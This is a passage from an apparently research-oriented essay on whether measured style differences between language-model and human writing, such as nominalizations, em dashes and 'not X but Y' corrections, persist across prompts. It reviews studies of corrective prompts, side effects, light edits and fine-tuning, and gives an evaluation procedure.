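Cost is probably the main reason why the full experiment is missing. With a standard deviation of 8 between texts, detecting a difference of 3 nominalizations between two prompts with 80% probability takes about

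2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 3² ≈ 112

writers for each prompt. Each person should see only one version, as in the study by Li and colleagues, because someone who sees two may guess what the experiment is about. That is feasible for two or three prompts but expensive for ten, so a researcher could reserve it for the prompts that moved the model's style most and least.

### A procedure for evaluators

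Terčon and Dobrovoljc call it "quite crucial" to use more than one prompt wording. It also matters when a researcher picks her claim, because if she does so after seeing the results, she can nearly always find something that stayed the same across prompts.

1. Write down the claim, including the feature, the models, the register and the range of prompts it should cover. State which of the five kinds of stability it needs and how small a gap would still matter.
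2. List the parts of the prompt that might cause the effect, such as the minimum length, the role, the opening words and the instruction itself.
3. Write about ten paraphrases that vary order, tone and sentence structure, and have people check that they still ask for the same text.
4. For each suspected cause, write a prompt that removes or replaces it.
5. Write one prompt that should change the style, and record the expected change.
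6. Run the original prompt at least twice to measure chance, then run all the others on the same set of topics.
7. Look at the prompt that should have changed the style. If nothing moved, fix the measure or the prompt before going on.
8. Report every model's result under every prompt, with the direction and size of the gap for each feature in the claim.
9. If the claim is about how models and people respond to the same request, give some of the prompts to people.

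An evaluator with little time should cut paraphrases before she cuts the prompts in step 4. She will usually learn more from five paraphrases and three prompts with different structures than from twenty paraphrases.

The wording of the conclusion should match the outcome. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Outcome | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Only one prompt tested | "With this prompt, the model used 50% more nominalizations than journalists did." |
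| The prompt that should change the style had no effect | "The test could not show whether the style is stable." |
| Only the ranking held | "Model A was closer to human text than model B under all ten prompts." |
| The overall distance held, but nobody checked features | "The model's text stayed about equally far from human text. The features responsible may have changed." |
| The direction held, but the size varied | "The model used more nominalizations than people under all ten prompts, by 3 to 11 per 1,000 words." |
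| The gap held under paraphrases only | "The gap does not depend on these wordings. The minimum length or the assistant role could still cause it." |
| The gap also held without each suspected cause | "The excess is probably a habit of this model when it writes news on request." |
| The gap held for some models only | "Model A showed the excess under every prompt, and model B only under formal ones." |
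| The gap held when people got the same prompts | "The model used more nominalizations than people who received the same request." |

Even a description of the difference as a habit names the register and includes the words "on request", because a test that uses only instructions can't show how the model writes without being instructed.

A difference that disappears when the prompt changes can be as useful as one that persists. Houkes and colleagues point out that when a result fails under a new set of assumptions, researchers can often identify the assumption it depended on. Suppose an excess of nominalizations survives ten paraphrases of a prompt but disappears when the minimum length is removed. The evaluator can no longer claim that the model overuses nominalizations in general, but she can identify the length requirement as a likely cause. She can test this by asking for 200, 400 and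 800 words and checking whether the excess grows.

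## Whether a better prompt can remove the difference

The three views differ most sharply on what happens when someone writes a prompt to make a model's style more human. The difference is a default habit of the model if a reasonable prompt removes it, and looks more like a limit of the model if nobody can find such a prompt.

The word "reasonable" matters because some prompts are certain to work. A researcher could paste in a journalist's article and tell the model to copy it, and the copy would match the original on every feature. A useful test allows only prompts that someone could write without already having the text. Some prompts that include sample text have already failed. Nieth and colleagues gave models three example texts, and none of the models came within the human baseline. Reinhart and colleagues told GPT-4o to match 500 words of human writing, and it still overused participial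 clauses.

### Why a failed search proves little

One prompt that removes the difference is enough to show that prompting can do so for that model and register. Failed prompts can't show that no prompt would work, because there are far too many to try. If a researcher draws 100 prompts at random and they all fail, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of prompts work, which could still be a huge number.

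Researchers choose which prompts to try, so a failed search is stronger evidence that no good prompt exists than a failed random search would be. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a good prompt exists, and that a skilled team would find it 60% of the time if it did. After one team fails, the probability that a good prompt exists falls to 29%. After three teams fail independently, it falls to 6%. It never reaches zero, and it falls more slowly if the teams try similar prompts.

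If a researcher tries 50 prompts and keeps the one whose output is closest to human text, that closeness is partly due to chance, so she should generate new texts from that prompt and measure the distance again.

### Prompts that target known giveaways

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked people who had studied the models' output to write prompts that would correct it. They used 16 datasets in nine languages, including news, student essays, peer reviews and tweets. For most datasets, they took 300 to 600 human texts and had models such as GPT-4o write counterparts. Nineteen native speakers with experience of language models tried to identify the human text, usually from a pair, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.

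The annotators noticed that model text contained few specific names, numbers and dates, and little that reflected the local culture. The texts were also similar in length, structure and mood, and often used bullet points. Non-English texts sometimes included stray words from other languages. The annotators then wrote new prompts asking for specific details, less formulaic structure and more variety, and the same models wrote the texts again.

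Wang, Xing and colleagues then sampled 200 to 600 of the new texts from each dataset. In a survey of six datasets, the annotators judged that the new prompts had fully or partly closed the gap in about half the cases. The same annotators repeated the detection test on 13 datasets, with an average accuracy of 72.5%. Accuracy fell in every dataset, but the 15-point drop in the average is a rough estimate because the average from the first test covers three more datasets. The annotators also knew what the new prompts asked for, which may have helped them spot the texts those prompts produced.

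Of 26 automatic detection methods, 19 were less accurate on the new texts. So the prompts changed something that both people and software respond to, but they didn't make the texts indistinguishable from human ones.

Not all of this change was in style. Names and dates are content, and the human texts may have lost their formatting during collection. Wang, Xing and colleagues did not count grammatical features, so we can't tell from their results whether the new prompts reduced, for example, nominalizations.

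Some habits persisted. Chinese essays still used the sequence "firstly, then, moreover, finally", and English peer reviews were still similar in length and structure. Arabic tweets still often ended in irrelevant hashtags and were sometimes inappropriately cheerful. Lack of variety may be especially hard to correct with one prompt, because a model that writes each text separately has no access to the others. Some of the uniformity may therefore come from using one template for hundreds of texts rather than from a limit of the model.

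### Telling a model to drop one habit

Instructions that target a single visible feature can work very well. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counts em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. When the prompt banned headings, bullet points, bold type and lists, Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.19 em dashes per 1,000 words, and it used none when the prompt also banned em dashes. GPT-5.4 used none under either prompt. In other models, the ban on formatting reduced em dashes but did not eliminate them.

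Banning particular words may leave the wider style in place. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed words to avoid. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, than in text the companion wrote without the ban. But words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages it initiated, compared with 3.5% of the messages people sent. The companion's messages were roughly twice as long, which explains only part of that gap.

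The same study gives a reason to check the prompt before attributing a habit to the model. The companion also wrote 184 entries about itself, and 99.5% of them opened with one of two stock phrases. The researchers first took this for the model's own style, then found that the prompt offered both phrases as examples.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) is the most detailed test of a single habit. Epanorthosis is a figure of speech in which a speaker corrects something just said, often replacing it with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia used a program to count forms such as "not X, but Y" in human texts and in texts by three Claude models of different sizes. The prompts named a genre but never mentioned epanorthosis.

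| Genre (English) | People, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The models overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers. Both results are tentative, since neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches are also old, including some by Lincoln and Jefferson, so part of the difference in speeches may reflect when they were written.

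The counting program can also mistake ordinary contrasts for corrections. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the cases it found in model text were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human text. Nobody has checked the English program. If it makes errors at the same rates, the corrected figures for informal answers are about 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people, and the underuse almost disappears. For speeches, they are about 27 and 2.5, so the models' rate is about 11 times the human rate instead of twice. The overuse in speeches therefore looks like a safer finding than the underuse in informal answers.

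### What each remedy achieved

Boggia tested the remedies in Italian, where the human rate, based on a small sample, was about 14 per 10,000 words for speeches and 12 for argument. The simplest was a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid phrases such as "not X but Y". Others were to generate six drafts and keep the one with the fewest such phrases, or to have the model rewrite its draft.

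The remaining two remedies were forms of fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected texts. Both used pairs of passages, one with the figure and one without. Preference tuning trains a model to favour one version over the other, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to produce the plain version directly.

| Remedy | Before, per 10,000 words | After, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
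| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Best of six drafts, all genres | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft, all genres | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Preference tuning, all genres | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, all genres | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The starting rates vary a lot because the tests used different prompts and models, so the table can't rank the remedies precisely. The instruction's effect on promotional text was not statistically significant, and Boggia reports no significance tests for the other remedies.

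Probably none of the three Claude models used the figure at the human rate in speeches and argument when given the instruction. The two larger models stopped using it altogether, while the smallest only roughly halved its use, so the averages are misleadingly close to the human rate.

One sentence in the prompt can remove this figure from the larger models' writing, which supports the prompt view in this case. But people use the figure too, so a model that never uses it still differs from them. Matching the human rate is harder. Boggia tried applying the supervised fine-tuning at partial strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argument was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate, but in speeches the figure had already vanished at half strength. At quarter strength, the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0. Each of these rates comes from only 12 texts, so some of the unevenness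 may be due to chance.

### Correcting one feature can shift others

Boggia counted only one family of phrases, so we don't know what else the instruction changed. A prompt that fixes one feature is less useful the more it disturbs others.

A prompt that removes one large difference can still leave model text further from human text overall. If model text exceeds human text in nominalizations by 1.25 standard deviations, removing that excess lowers the squared distance between the average model text and the average human text by 1.25², or about 1.56. If the same prompt also moves 20 other features, which had matched human text, by 0.3 standard deviations each, it adds 20 × 0.3² = 1.8 to the squared distance, although few readers would notice any of the 20 shifts.

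Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, found that asking a model for one quality often changes others too. They told eight models to be friendly, professional, polite and so on, using 13 adjectives in all. For each adjective, another model compared the responses with neutral ones of similar length and chose which showed more of each of the 13 qualities. If an instruction had no effect on a quality, its responses would be chosen about 50% of the time.

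The win rate for qualities the prompt had not requested differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Some of this is unsurprising because a polite reply usually sounds friendlier too. But in everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models seem less professional. Asking for helpful replies also made them more outgoing, while asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful.

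Cho and colleagues then tried to correct one strong side effect for each model in each of two kinds of conversation, with prompts such as "be friendly but professional". These prompts raised the win rate for the suppressed quality, or lowered it for an unwanted one, by an average of 28.5 points. However, the win rate for the originally requested quality fell by 13.5 points. It fell by 22 to 27 points with three other methods, two of which retrained the models.

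These are a model's judgements of broad qualities, not counts of grammatical features. But friendly replies added the adjectives "wonderful", "great" and "lovely", so a researcher who makes a prompt friendlier to get less formal text might increase attributive adjectives, which models already tend to overuse.

### Asking for a light edit

A prompt could also reduce the difference by asking the model to make only small edits to text a person has already written, such as grammar corrections, which should leave most of the style unchanged. Shan and colleagues found that stylistic features distinguished human text from model-edited text much less effectively than from text a model had written from scratch. However, models often change more than they are asked to when editing.

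In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. Some of the 12 prompts asked for better grammar, clarity, flow or readability, and others asked for a rephrased, shorter, plainer, more formal or more academic version. They scored each text's complexity from its vocabulary and sentence structure, then measured how much the scores varied between texts.

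They report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21–50% and that the trend held across models and prompts. The table shows the changes for the two prompts in their main results, calculated from the published variances.

| Model | Abstracts, "rephrase" | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, "rephrase" | Stories, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
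| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and 10 of those decreases were statistically significant. In the remaining case, Llama's texts became more varied when it was prompted to improve the abstracts' grammar, although they became more alike when it was prompted to rephrase the same abstracts. The general trend is therefore well supported, but the size of the change, and in one case its direction, depended on the prompt.

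Prompts for formal text and for plain text ask for different changes, so similar results from both are better evidence than similar results from paraphrases of one prompt would be. But all 12 prompts ask for some kind of rewriting, and none tells the model to keep the author's style. Several of the vocabulary measures also depend on text length, so the variance could fall partly because the rewritten texts became more similar in length.

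*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes prompts that ask for much less. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts under five kinds of prompt: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar corrections only, completion and expansion.

Completion and expansion changed the meaning most, but the changes were large even when the model was asked only to correct grammar. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

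The prompt for minimal edits preserved the style little better than the prompt for general improvement. Each range in the table spans the results for the three models.

| Change from the student's draft | General improvement | Minimal edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | +57% to +90% | +40% to +87% |
| Pronouns | −40% to −60% | −31% to −56% |

The experts' feedback often called for new claims or evidence, which conflicts with an instruction to make only minimal edits. But this conflict doesn't seem to explain the changes, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without the feedback.

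Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting largely preserved meaning. Of the rewritten texts, 87% scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. The two findings are compatible because a text can keep its topic and most of its points while its conclusion changes. The essays also argue for a position, whereas many stories and abstracts don't. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also compares the models' changes with the much smaller ones that students made to their own drafts.

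### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

If no prompt removes a difference, training might. Researchers have compared the two mainly by asking models to imitate particular authors.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could imitate 400 ordinary writers through prompting alone. They gave models a summary of a text to write, with or without five examples of the author's work. A program trained on human writing then judged whether the result and the author's own version came from the same person. The table shows how often it attributed both to the same person, for the four models tested both ways.

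| Kind of text | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The news figures are weak evidence about style, because the program accepted nearly all the articles even when the model had seen none of the author's work. It was probably responding to the shared topic. The blog figures are more informative. Examples roughly doubled the success rate, but about four in five posts still failed. Increasing the number of examples from two to ten had little effect, so adding more seems unlikely to remove the difference for these models.

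Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested prompting and fine-tuning as ways to imitate famous authors. Writers from leading creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same, using prompts that contained instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Readers saw a human and a model passage without labels and chose the one closer to the author's style.

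| Readers | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| 516 other readers | 51% | 80% |

(The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. For the trained writers these are 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 with fine-tuning, which look more dramatic because they square the ratio of wins to losses.)

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal among expert readers. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller advantage for fine-tuning in much shorter texts. When Qwen3 8B wrote titles for research papers, its score for word overlap with the real titles was 0.461 after fine-tuning and 0.372 with five examples in the prompt. Word overlap depends heavily on content, so this is weak evidence about style.

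Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on complete works but put only a few examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning's advantage over prompting could come from the amount of text as well as the method. The human passages were imitations, so a fine-tuned model whose passages readers prefer may still write differently from the original author. Readers' choices don't show whether the model uses nominalizations or participial clauses at the author's rate.

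Still, the reversal is large enough to be evidence that models of this kind can learn to write in these styles. It doesn't show that a prompt could achieve the same result, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. A difference could persist under every prompt anyone has tried and still disappear after a modest amount of training, which in this experiment cost a median of $81 per author, including generating the text.
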